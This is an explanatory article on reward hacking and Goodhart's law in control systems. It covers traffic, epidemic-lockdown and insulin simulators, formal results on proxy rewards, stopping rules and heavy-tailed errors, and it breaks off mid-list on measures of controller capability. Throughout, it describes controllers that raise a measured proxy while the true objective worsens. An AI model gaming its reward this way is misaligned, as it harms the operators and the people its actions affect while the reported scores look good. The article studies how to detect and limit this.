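# Optimising a proxy reward in control systems whose true objective is rarely or never observed

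## What a proxy objective is and why the true one goes unmeasured

A control system repeatedly acts on a process and adjusts its actions based on sensor readings. Traffic signals and insulin pumps work this way, and so, loosely, does a government that tightens or relaxes restrictions as an epidemic grows or shrinks. Designers usually define good performance by giving the controller a number to optimise. That number is nearly always a proxy, a quantity that instruments can measure easily and continuously, such as average speed, queue length or positive tests. The true objective is what the operators want, such as short journeys or few infections. A controller can improve its proxy while the true objective gets worse, and nobody will notice unless someone measures the true objective.

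The British economist Charles Goodhart expressed the core idea of what is now called Goodhart's law in a 1975 article on monetary policy. The law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In a control system, this can happen without anyone gaming the figures, because the search for a higher score is enough to cause it.

### A controller and its score

Much of the research on this problem uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies*, built a simulated town of 1,000 people with hospital room for 10, in which such a program acts as the government. At the end of each simulated day, the program receives the totals from an imperfect testing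 scheme and the number of people in hospital. It then raises, lowers or keeps the stage of restrictions, which runs from 0 to 4, and collects a reward.

A reward function $R(s,a)$ gives a number to each action $a$ taken in each state $s$ of the process. In the simulated town it is, apart from a small extra penalty for changing the stage,

$$r = -0.4\,\max\!\left(\frac{n-C}{C},\,0\right) - 0.1\left(\frac{\text{stage}}{4}\right)^{1.5}$$

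where $n$ is the number of people in critical condition and $C$ is the hospital's capacity. By this formula a day at the strictest stage costs 0.1, exactly as much as an overflow of a quarter of the hospital's capacity. Is that the right price? Kompella and colleagues themselves call their costing of the stages arbitrary and say that real policy makers would put in actual economic costs.

A policy is the rule by which the controller picks its actions. The usual notation is $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. (The program in the simulated town has to work from part of the state, because it never sees the true number of infections.) The return of a policy is the reward it collects over time, with later rewards counting for less. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, write it as

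$$J(\pi,R) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[R(s_0,a_0)+\gamma R(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2)+\cdots\bigr]$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, sets how fast later rewards lose weight. The factor $1-\gamma$ only brings the total back to the scale of a single reward.

How often does the policy visit each combination of state and action? The occupancy measure answers this, with the same discounting:

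$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t=s,\ a_t=a)$$

The last factor is the probability that the policy, at step $t$, is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. The return is then just an average of rewards weighted by visits, $J(\pi,R)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)R(s,a)$. If we write $\tilde R$ for the proxy and subtract one return from the other, we get

$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi,R)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,\bigl[\tilde R(s,a)-R(s,a)\bigr]$$

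So a proxy can be very wrong about a situation and do no harm, as long as the policy never reaches that situation. Optimising the proxy changes the policy, which changes the weights in this sum.

To judge whether an optimised policy has made things worse, one needs something to compare it with. That is the reference policy, a known and acceptable way of running the system, which some papers call the base or trusted policy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, suggest building one from rules of thumb or taking over a policy already in use. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) the reference policy for traffic imitates a standard model of human driving, and the one for the pandemic simulator imitates a mixture of realistic and hand-crafted lockdown policies.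 Reward hacking, on the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, occurs when a policy optimised for a reasonable proxy (one that correlates with the true reward under the reference policy) ends up with

$$J(\pi,R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)$$

Reward hacking is a stricter condition than misspecification. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call a proxy misspecified if the best policy for the proxy earns less true reward than the best policy for the true reward. Most real proxies are probably misspecified in this sense, and many are useful anyway. A proxy is hacked only if optimising it leaves the operators worse off than keeping their existing policy would have.

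### The on-ramp, with invented numbers

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports a set of simulator experiments. In one, a computer-controlled car has to merge from an on-ramp, and the proxy rewards the average speed of all cars. In a far simpler version with invented numbers, twenty cars are on a 1,200 m stretch of highway and one waits on the ramp. If it merges, the others have to make room, and all 21 cars drive at 20 m/s and take 60 s. If the controller holds it on the ramp for 600 s, the other twenty drive at 24 m/s and take 50 s.

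| | The car merges | The car waits 600 s |
|---|---|---|
| Mean speed (proxy) | 20 m/s | (20 × 24 + 0) / 21 = 22.9 m/s |
| Mean journey time (true objective) | 60 s | (20 × 50 + 600) / 21 = 76 s |

The proxy improves by about a seventh and the true objective worsens by about a quarter. (The 76 s counts only the held car's wait. Its own drive afterwards would add between two and three seconds to the mean.)

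With these numbers, holding the car for less than 260 s would lower the mean journey time as well as raising mean speed, though the driver on the ramp might object. But mean speed stays at 22.9 m/s throughout the wait, so it can't show when the wait has become too long. A different average, the total distance the twenty cars drive divided by the total time all 21 spend, would have revealed the problem. It is 24,000 m over 1,600 s, or 15 m/s, well below the 20 m/s that merging gives.

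### Misweighting, ontological and scope misspecification

Pan and colleagues sort faulty proxies into three kinds, using traffic examples. In misweighting, the proxy contains the right quantities in the wrong proportions. Suppose a city wants short commutes and gentle acceleration, because hard acceleration raises emissions. A proxy that gives acceleration too little weight will allow too much pollution. In ontological misspecification, the proxy uses a different quantity for the same concept. "Congestion" can mean long commutes or low speeds, and the ramp example shows what can happen when a designer substitutes one for the other. In scope misspecification, the proxy measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time. A city that monitors speed only on its highways, because sensors on every road would cost too much, may push congestion onto local streets.

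These categories overlap. Pan and colleagues class a lockdown proxy that ignores political cost as ontological, but one could equally call it a misweighting that gives political cost a weight of zero. A proxy can also have two faults at once. If the sensors in the ramp example covered only the highway, the stationary car would drop out of the average, which would rise to 24 m/s.

Finding and fixing the ramp problem depends on having a log of journey times. An operator with such a log would have noticed the problem within the hour and changed the proxy, whatever its fault was called.

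### Five ways in which the true objective escapes measurement

Engineers have long used substitutes for quantities they cannot measure directly. In many chemical and biochemical plants, according to *Semi-supervised Learning for Data-driven Soft-sensing of Biological and Chemical Processes* (2021), measurements of product quality arrive every other hour, day or even week, while disturbances that affect quality can appear within minutes. Between measurements, plants use soft sensors, which are models that estimate quality from readings that are always available. According to *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024), engineers validate a soft sensor offline before installing it, check that its estimates follow the laboratory data, and retrain it or change the algorithm if they do not. *The Value and Use of Data in Chemical Engineering Practice* (Samavedham and Lakshminarayanan,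 2022) describes the same practice for a whole plant, where engineers collect performance data continuously and start a new investigation whenever performance differs greatly from what they expected.

A soft sensor is a proxy, but usually a harmless one, because engineers can eventually correct it against a laboratory measurement. They can also use that measurement to tune the system on the real goal, stop it in time when something goes wrong, and check after deployment whether it worked. How much of this they can still do when the true objective goes unmeasured depends on why it is unmeasured.

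Some objectives are never measured, such as the political cost of a lockdown. Pan and colleagues point out that restrictions imposed before there are clear signs of infection may provoke public unrest, but no instrument measures that cost from day to day. Polls and elections give hints, but neither gives a figure for one week at one stage of restrictions. All three safeguards are therefore missing. Designers have no data for setting the weight of political cost in the reward, no warning if the controller drives that cost up, and no way to audit it afterwards except by judgement.

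Other objectives can be measured, but only infrequently because of the expense. To learn how many people are infected, one can test a random sample whether or not they have symptoms. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) ran such a survey in the UK from 2020 to 2023, at a direct cost of £988.5 million. When the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) announced a pause in data collection, its director general of data, Steven Riley, said that surveillance would remain "proportionate and cost effective". ONS published the final weekly release, *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Infection Survey, UK*, on 24 March 2023. *Improving local prevalence estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infections using a causal debiasing framework* (Nicholson, Lehmann and colleagues, 2021) notes that the precision of large random surveys can be low at the level of a single local authority. An engineer could tune on such data, slowly and with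 few points, and could check results afterwards for as long as the measurements were funded. A failure that began and ended between two measurements, or within one district, would go undetected.

Deaths are recorded almost everywhere, but the counts arrive late. One official UK count, which Nicholson and colleagues cite, includes people who died within 28 days of a positive test, so the number of deaths following one day's positive tests is final only four weeks later. A controller that adjusts restrictions daily, like the one in the simulated town, makes 28 more decisions in that time. The delay mainly removes the chance to stop a bad policy early. It also makes the controller harder to tune, since each death could result from decisions made in any of several weeks. The final count still allows an honest check of the policy afterwards.

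Measuring only part of the population is more misleading, because it produces plenty of numbers. People who get tested differ from people who don't. Nicholson and colleagues express this difference as the logarithm of an odds ratio, which divides an infected person's odds of getting tested by an uninfected person's odds. A value of 3 means that the odds are about 20 times higher for infected people. Suppose that 1% of a town of 100,000 are infected, a fifth of the infected get tested, the odds ratio is 20 and the tests make no errors. About 14% of the tests come back positive, which is fourteen times the true infection rate, while the positives amount to only 0.2% of the population, a fifth of the true rate.

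Real gaps are about this large. *“Boosting” Surveillance for a More Impactful Public Health Response* describes a survey of 1,030 adults in New York City in early 2022. The results implied that about 1.8 million adults had caught the virus over ten weeks, while the city recorded 552,084 cases at all ages in the same period. *Global seroprevalence of SARS-CoV-2 antibodies*, a review of antibody surveys, estimates that past infections were 18.1 times the reported number, with ratios from 6 to 602 across world regions.

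Variation in the share of infections that tests miss matters more than the size of that share. If tests missed the same share everywhere and always, a controller that minimised positive tests would also minimise infections, because multiplying a reward by a positive constant does not change which policy is best. But the share varies with testing capacity and with people's willingness to come forward, so a fall in positive tests can mean less infection or less testing. It is also unsafe to infer what works from such data. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* explains that restricting an analysis to people who were tested or in hospital can create associations that do not exist in the general population, or reverse ones that do.

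Finally, the objective may be impossible to measure even when every relevant quantity is recorded, because it is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. A health ministry wants infections avoided, and a road authority that installs a ramp controller wants minutes saved. The definition of reward hacking also relies on such a comparison, between the true returns of two policies on the same process, but a real highway can run only one policy at a time. Logs from before the change are only a partial substitute, because demand, weather and roadworks will have changed too. The problem is most serious for the check after deployment, when operators know this month's journey times but not what the old policy would have produced. They also cannot be sure when to stop the controller, because a bad week that it caused looks much like one that would have happened anyway.

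An objective can go unmeasured for several of these reasons at once. In an epidemic, testing detects infections late and in only part of the population, and random samples are taken only when there is money for them.

### The true reward inside a simulator

Simulator studies largely escape these difficulties. The simulated town provides an exact count of infections for evaluation, even though the program that sets the restrictions never receives it. Kompella and colleagues chose their learning algorithm partly because, during training, the component that grades actions could use the true totals while the component that picks actions received only test results. Researchers can also run two policies from the same starting point and measure the difference in outcomes. Operators of real systems usually can do neither. Pan and colleagues warn that people who run traffic systems or manage an epidemic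 may see the true reward "only sporadically or not at all". Laidlaw and colleagues train some policies directly on the true reward to see how well a controller could do, but call this option "impossible in practice".

The true reward in a simulator is also true by stipulation, because the researchers wrote its formula. In their insulin experiments, Pan and colleagues treat a low expected cost of treatment as what the patient really wants and a medical risk score as the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues, using a related simulator, treat the patient's health as the true objective and use a proxy that favours cheaper insulin treatment. The two choices are reasonable for different patients. A measured loss of true reward in a simulator is therefore the loss to operators who want exactly what the formula contains.

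## Mathematical results on why proxies fail when optimised

Researchers specify the true objective in a proof, just as they do in a simulator, but a proof's conclusion holds for every system that meets its assumptions. The operator has to judge whether a real highway or hospital meets them, so the assumptions below matter as much as the theorems.

### Omitted quantities that share a resource

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who cares about several attributes of the world but writes a proxy that contains only some of them. The designer always prefers more of each attribute, but a resource constraint stops them all from rising together. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The optimiser raises the proxy as high as the constraint allows.

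In an invented example, a traffic signal has 12 units of green time to divide among three approaches. The true value is $\sqrt{x_1}+\sqrt{x_2}+\sqrt{x_3}$, where $x_i$ is the green time of approach $i$, so an extra unit helps most where green time is shortest. Only the first two approaches have detectors, so the proxy is $\sqrt{x_1}+\sqrt{x_2}$. At the start, the signal leaves 3 units unused.

| Green time $(x_1,x_2,x_3)$ | Proxy | True value |
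|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 5), at the start | 2.83 | 5.06 |
| (3.5, 3.5, 5), after spending the slack | 3.74 | 5.98 |
| (6, 6, 0), after draining the third approach | 4.90 | 4.90 |

While there is slack, the proxy and the true value rise together, and anyone who evaluated the proxy during this phase would think it excellent. Once the slack is used up, the proxy can rise only by taking units from the third approach. Taking the first unit still raises the true value, which peaks at 6.00 when each approach has 4 units. The true value then falls, slowly at first. It is still 5.69 when the third approach has 1 unit left. It drops below its starting level only when less than about 0.03 units remain, so an operator who checked it shortly before the end would still have found an improvement over the start.

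The proof shows that if the optimiser settles in a state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. Suppose one were above its floor. Lowering it slightly would free some of the resource, which could go to an attribute in the proxy and so raise the proxy. The original state would then not be the best one for the proxy, so the optimiser would not have settled there.

How much harm this does depends on two further conditions. The first is that, for any given amount, the feasible states worth at least that much form a bounded set (strictly, a compact one). Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. The second is that the lowest possible level of an omitted attribute is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under these conditions every incomplete proxy eventually takes the true value below any chosen threshold, and that this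 guarantee fails without the boundedness condition. Diminishing returns are enough for boundedness, provided that value and resource use each add up separately across attributes and that the resources needed for each further unit of an attribute never fall close to zero. If a unit of green time were worth the same on every approach, moving it between approaches would lose no value and the incomplete proxy would do no harm.

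In the signal example, the loss is limited because the third approach's allocation cannot fall below zero. If the junction instead guaranteed that approach 2 units, the signal would end at (5, 5, 2) with a true value of 5.89, well above its starting value. If the signal had started at (2, 2, 1), worth 3.83, the true value would have risen even with the third approach reduced to zero. The theorem also establishes only that the fall comes eventually, which might be within an hour or after the controller has been taken out of service. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises a related proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimising a finite set of evaluation measures must under-invest effort in whatever aspects of quality those measures omit.

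One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is to limit impact by holding every omitted attribute at its current value. The signal would stop at (3.5, 3.5, 5), and every gain in the proxy up to that point would also be a gain in the true objective. They admit that this is hard to require of a controller when there are many omitted attributes and some are unknown.

The other remedy is for a person to revise the proxy at regular intervals. This fails in the worst case, because an optimiser could wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the first review, so the only safe course would be to switch it off at once. The remedy therefore assumes an efficient optimiser, which takes from omitted attributes only what it can use to raise the proxy. The person includes in the proxy the attributes with the highest sensitivity (the value gained per unit of resource), lets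 the optimiser run briefly, and then chooses again. In the signal example, the sensitivities start at 0.35, 0.35 and 0.22, so the proxy should include the first two approaches. At (4, 4, 4) all three are 0.25, and the person should stop. For this to work, the controller must not move far between reviews, and the person must see the whole state, including the approach without detectors.

### Proxies that no policy can hack

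Could a designer find a proxy so good that raising it never lowers the true reward? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy $\tilde R$ and a true reward $R$ hackable if there are two policies with

$$J(\pi,\tilde R)<J(\pi',\tilde R)\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi,R)>J(\pi',R)$$

and unhackable otherwise. This is a much stricter test than comparison with a reference policy, since a single disagreement between any two policies is enough to fail it.

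Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. If the robot can't partly clean a room, a proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. Omitting the kitchen is safe because it is worth no more than either of the rooms the proxy counts. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more.

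Even the safe proxy fails once the robot may act at random. If it cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else, it earns 0.6 on both the proxy and the true reward. If it cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen, it earns 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Suppose the set of available policies has some volume, meaning that all the action probabilities can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set. Then an unhackable proxy must rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two gives every policy the same return. This is because return is a weighted sum over the occupancy measure, and so linear in it. Policies with equal return therefore lie on flat, parallel surfaces. If the proxy's surfaces are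 not parallel to the true reward's, they cross, and from any crossing point some small step raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If they are parallel, the two rankings are either identical or exactly reversed.

The proof requires no assumptions about how the process behaves. It also covers the set of all policies within some margin of the best proxy return, so the result still holds if a designer excludes policies that score badly.

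If the policies are restricted to a finite list, however, an unhackable proxy that ranks them differently nearly always exists. To construct one, Skalse and colleagues rotate the surfaces of equal true reward until two policies that were ranked differently first tie. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for instance, a proxy that separates them either agrees with the true reward's ranking or reverses it. The finite result can apply to a road authority that chooses among a dozen fixed signal plans, but not to one that adjusts the probability of each action continuously.

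Most hackable proxies may never cause trouble, though. The definition counts disagreements over policies that an optimiser is very unlikely to find, such as one where a dishwashing robot happens to solve climate change but scores badly on dishes. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem rules out a general assurance against hacking, but does not establish how often optimisation goes wrong or at what point.

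### The geometry of gain and loss

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) use the same linearity to locate that point. In a finite process, the occupancy measures of all policies form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never randomise. Each reward function corresponds to a direction through this solid. Karwowski and colleagues remove from each direction the components that no policy can influence, then measure the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's. An angle of 0° means that the two rewards rank all policies identically.

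Suppose training starts inside the solid and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. At first this is the proxy's own direction, so the true reward also rises if the angle between the two is below 90°. Eventually the path reaches a face, where the policy has stopped taking some action and cannot take it any less often. The path then slides along the face in the direction that still raises the proxy fastest. If this new direction makes an angle of more than 90° with the true reward, the true reward starts to fall while the proxy keeps rising. The path may bend many times, and after each bend the proxy gains less per unit of distance, so the path points further away from the proxy's own direction and losses become more likely late in training.

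The stopping rule follows from this picture. If the operator knows that the angle is at most $\theta$, training should stop before the first step for which

$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1},\tilde R)-J(\pi_i,\tilde R)}{\lVert\mu_{\pi_{i+1}}-\mu_{\pi_i}\rVert}<\sin\theta\,\lVert \tilde R\rVert$$

where $\lVert\tilde R\rVert$ is the length of the proxy's direction vector, again without the components that no policy can influence. The left side is the gain in proxy per unit of distance travelled.

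With $\theta=30°$, training stops when the proxy rises at less than half its full speed. If the path is sliding along a face at 70° to the proxy, the proxy rises at $\cos 70°$, or 0.34, of full speed, so training stops. The true reward could lie 30° beyond the proxy, at 100° to the path, and would then fall with every further step. Stopping prevents this loss, but it forgoes a large gain if the true reward instead lies 30° on the near side of the proxy, at 40° to the path.

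Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small artificial processes (grids, trees and random transitions), with randomly drawn true rewards and proxies at varying angles to them. In 19.3% of 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation intensified. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the process. Losses were smaller when the angle between the proxy and the true reward was small.

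The 19.3% figure is weak evidence about proxies that engineers choose with care, because the proxies behind it were drawn at random. The falls are also measured from the peak, so a policy past its peak could still be better than the initial one. The stopping rule's more serious weakness is its reliance on $\theta$. If the true angle exceeds the operator's bound, the policy may end up as bad as one trained with no stopping rule.

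### Selecting the largest measurement errors

A proxy that is right on average can still fail when optimised, because optimisation tends to select options whose scores are too high. Suppose a road authority scores 10,000 candidate signal plans in a simulator and shortlists the top ten. Each score is the plan's true gain plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The shortlisted plans will have an average true gain of about 2.4, roughly half their average score. If a software fault also adds between 50 and 500 to ten scores picked at random, those ten plans will fill the shortlist. Their true gain will average zero because the fault affected plans at random.

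*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves theorems that make this contrast precise. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-ct}$, as with power laws, and light-tailed otherwise. If the score is the sum of the true value and an independent error with a much heavier tail, an extremely high score is almost certainly due to the error. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore yields ever larger errors, and the expected true value returns to what it was without selection.

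A common safeguard is to penalise the policy's Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference policy. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty fails when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. If the reference policy reaches an error of 10,000 with probability $10^{-12}$, raising that probability to 1 in 1,000 adds 10 to the average proxy score but produces a divergence of only about 0.02. The policy behaves as before 99.9% of the time, so its true value hardly changes. If the error were standard normal, the same change would produce a divergence of about 50,000.

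Capping the score removes the heavy tail, but Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading program with capped profits and losses has no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, derive a rule of thumb for how narrowly one can safely select candidates using a proxy with thick-tailed errors. If the proxy and the true value have a correlation of 0.99 over all candidates, selecting more narrowly than the top 14% can be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors and a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about one candidate in 50 billion.

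These calculations assume that the error is independent of the true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption for two families of distributions. The table lists the main cases.

| True value | Error | True value as selection tightens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No upper limit | Independent, tail thinner than any exponential | Grows without limit | Kwa and colleagues |
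| Normal | Normal with smaller variance, correlated or not | Grows without limit | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| Between 0 and 1 | Independent, exponential | Rises, then levels off | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Between 0 and 1 | Independent, power law | Rises, then falls back to the unselected average | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Power law | Independent, power law with a thinner tail | Keeps rising | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
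| Exponential | Power law, largest where the true value is low | Falls to its minimum | Majka and El-Mhamdi |

In the last case a thinner tail makes the true value fall faster, the opposite of the usual pattern. Thin tails offer no general protection once errors depend on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give a neat counterexample in which the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when the true value lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is unbiased and its errors are light-tailed, yet very high scores come almost entirely from mediocre options. (They give the limiting true value as 0. It works out at 1, because high scores favour the top of that range, but either way it stops growing.)

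Dependence of this kind can arise when a controller changes the system it was tested on. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommendation program whose users come to like what they have already seen. The proxy underestimates how strongly this happens. Across 100,000 settings of the program, the correlation between the proxy and true satisfaction was 0.8. The setting with the best proxy score had a true score of 986, while the best available true score was 56,539.

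### When optimising a proxy does little harm

The clearest benign case is the normally distributed one analysed by Majka and El-Mhamdi, who call it benign Goodhart. As selection becomes stricter, the correlation between proxy and true value among the top scorers shrinks towards zero, so the proxy stops predicting which of them is better, but their average true value keeps rising. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the effect weak when further selection is useless and strong when it is harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) limits this ordering to the distributions analysed so far.

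The location of a proxy's error can matter more than its size. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example with a handful of possible outputs and two proxies, each of which overrates some output by as much as 0.9. The first proxy overrates outputs that the initial policy rarely produces. Optimising it raises the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67 before the reward declines, and a restricted form of search ends at 0.60. The second proxy overrates an output that is already common. Optimising it lowers the true reward from the start, and the restricted search ends at 0.04. In this example, restricting the search helped only when the initial policy rarely produced the overrated outputs.

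Some errors in a proxy reward have little effect on training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses policy gradient, a common training method that makes actions with above-average scores more likely. If an action's score is wrong but below the initial average, the action generally does not become more likely, so the error is harmless unless that action was the best one available.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) gives an exact formula for a gentler method, in which the controller imitates those of its past runs that counted as successes. In each state, the true improvement from using a proxy definition of success, divided by the improvement from using the real one, is

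$$\sqrt{\tilde I/I}\;\times\;\text{Corr}$$

$I$ measures how strongly the choice of action affects the chance of real success, and $\tilde I$ does the same for proxy success. The correlation is between how much each action helps real success and how much it helps proxy success, over the actions that the current policy takes. With a correlation of 0.5 and $\tilde I$ nine times as large as $I$, the result is 1.5, so the proxy works better than the real criterion. Queue length might work better than annual road deaths for this reason, because a signal's choices affect the queue at once but hardly affect the death toll. If the correlation is negative, imitation does damage. Laidlaw and colleagues also start from a correlation under the reference policy, and use it to derive a lower bound on the true reward.

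A proxy that is safe for a weak optimiser may be disastrous for a strong one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, however little information a designer can convey about the true reward, some proxy improves on the status quo if the controller's capabilities are limited enough. It also proves that a sufficiently capable controller causes a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information. The first result shows that a safe level of capability exists, but the operator still has to find it.

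### What an operator would have to know

To apply the omitted-attribute theorem, an operator needs to know which quantities the proxy omits and what resources they share with the ones it includes. Engineering knowledge often provides this. For example, an operator knows that more green time for the main road leaves less for the side road, and can set a minimum green time for the side road without measuring delays there. But choosing a good minimum, or revising the proxy as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest, requires measurements from the side road. Engineering knowledge also doesn't help with attributes that nobody has thought of.

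An operator can accept Skalse and colleagues' negative result without any data. Their positive result for finite lists of policies is less useful, because building the unhackable proxy requires knowing how the true reward ranks the policies, and anyone who knew that could pick the best policy without a proxy.

The stopping rule needs an upper bound on the angle. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from expensive evaluations of the true reward, such as expert judgement, so an operator with occasional measurements might be able to do this. The bound would be a guess for something like the political cost of a lockdown, and impossibility results for corrupted or missing rewards make it doubtful that more proxy data would improve the guess. Guessing too high is safe but can stop training earlier than necessary. At 90°, the rule ends training as soon as the path slides along its first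 face.

The tail of the error is the hardest of these to know. Operators can plot the proxy's distribution, and *Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses the thickness of its upper tail under the reference policy to analyse how aggressively to select. Kwa and colleagues consider a light-tailed proxy strong evidence of light-tailed error, though they allow for unusual exceptions, and they found mostly light tails in two reward models for language models. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe an exception that seems quite likely in control systems. The proxy stays within narrow limits while the true value can become extremely bad, so the error is as extreme as the harm. The on-ramp example fits because mean speed is bounded but the held car's wait is not.

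Spot checks can easily miss such cases. If one outcome in 1,000 is disastrous, an audit of 100 outcomes will contain none about 90% of the time. Majka and El-Mhamdi acknowledge that neither the goal nor the error is observable in practice, and propose combining several proxies for the same goal. That should help if the proxies fail in different circumstances. Two speed averages from the same highway detectors would both leave out the car on the ramp, but a count of cars entering and leaving the ramp would include it.

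## Simulator experiments on traffic, epidemics and insulin

Pan and colleagues used experiments to study two questions that the theorems leave open: how often the proxies engineers choose go wrong, and how capable a controller has to be before they do. They wrote nine faulty proxies for four simulators, trained controllers of varying capability on them, and scored the controllers on a true reward that was not used in training.

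### The four simulators

In the traffic simulator, called Flow, a few computer-controlled cars share a highway with simulated human drivers. The human drivers follow a standard model, in which each goes as fast as possible and slows down when too close to the car in front. Pan and colleagues used two stretches of road. One has an on-ramp, and the other is a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to two and then to one, with one to four controlled cars among 10 to 20 human-driven ones. The controller sets the acceleration of its own cars. It observes only the positions and speeds of those cars and of the cars immediately ahead of and behind them.

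The epidemic simulator, built by Kompella and colleagues, models a town where a controller adjusts restrictions daily based on test results. Outbreaks arise when inhabitants meet at particular places, so changing the restrictions changes how the disease spreads. Pan and colleagues based the make-up of the population and the infection rate on data from Austin, Texas. In the version that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later used, an episode lasts 192 days.

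People with type 1 diabetes cannot produce insulin, the hormone that controls blood glucose, so they must take it as a drug. Too little causes high glucose and chronic complications, and too much causes low glucose, which can lead to coma or death. Existing systems for automating the dosing ask patients to announce their meals, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (2020) aimed to remove that requirement. Pan and colleagues reused its simulator, which extends one that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. Every five minutes the controller receives the last four hours of insulin doses and noisy glucose readings, and sets the next dose. It has to infer from the readings that the patient has eaten.

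The fourth simulator is the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies over a river and earns points by destroying enemies. The controller receives the screen's pixels as input and picks one of 18 moves. Unlike the other three simulators, the game has no operator whose interests could suffer.

### Nine proxies, five failures

| Simulator | True objective | Fault in the proxy | Kind of fault | True reward falls as networks grow | Phase transition |
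|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short journeys, gentle driving | Too little weight on acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Same | Too little weight on lane changes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Speed replaces journey time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Speed counts only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Balance of economic, health and political cost | Too little weight on health | Misweighting | No | No |
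| Epidemic | Same | Political cost missing | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Atari | High score, smooth movement | Too little weight on smoothness | Misweighting | No | No |
| Atari | Same | Penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Insulin | Low expected cost of treatment | Health risk replaces cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

(For the insulin task, the summary table in the paper itself names low health risk as the objective. The paper's text makes cost the objective and health risk the proxy, as here.)

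A "yes" in the fifth column means that larger networks earned less true reward than smaller ones trained on the same proxy. This differs slightly from reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, which involves comparison with an outside reference policy such as ordinary human driving. A "no" does not show that a proxy is good, because the true reward could be mediocre at every network size.

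Only one of the four misweightings lowered the true reward, while three of the four ontological faults and the single scope fault did. Nine cases give no more than a hint that omitting a quantity, or replacing it with another, is more dangerous than getting its weight wrong. Five of nine is also not a reliable failure rate, because Pan and colleagues designed the proxies to be faulty, and nobody knows how these faults compare with those of proxies in real use.

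### Four ways to make a controller more capable

In the main experiment, Pan and colleagues varied the width and depth of the neural networks. The training methods use two networks, one that picks actions and one that estimates how much reward will follow, and the two were always the same size. The largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulator. In the failing cases, larger networks generally earned more proxy reward and less true reward.

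Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a larger network is not always a more capable controller, so they checked three other measures of capability, each in one simulator.

- **Training steps.** In the Atari game, with too little weight on smooth flying, longer training raised both rewards at first. Then the proxy went on rising while the true reward fell. (The table has a "no" for this proxy because it records the effect of network size.)
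- **Fineness of action.** In the traffic simulator, they rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of some step. With a smaller step, the controller could act more precisely. The proxy stayed roughly constant and the true reward fell.
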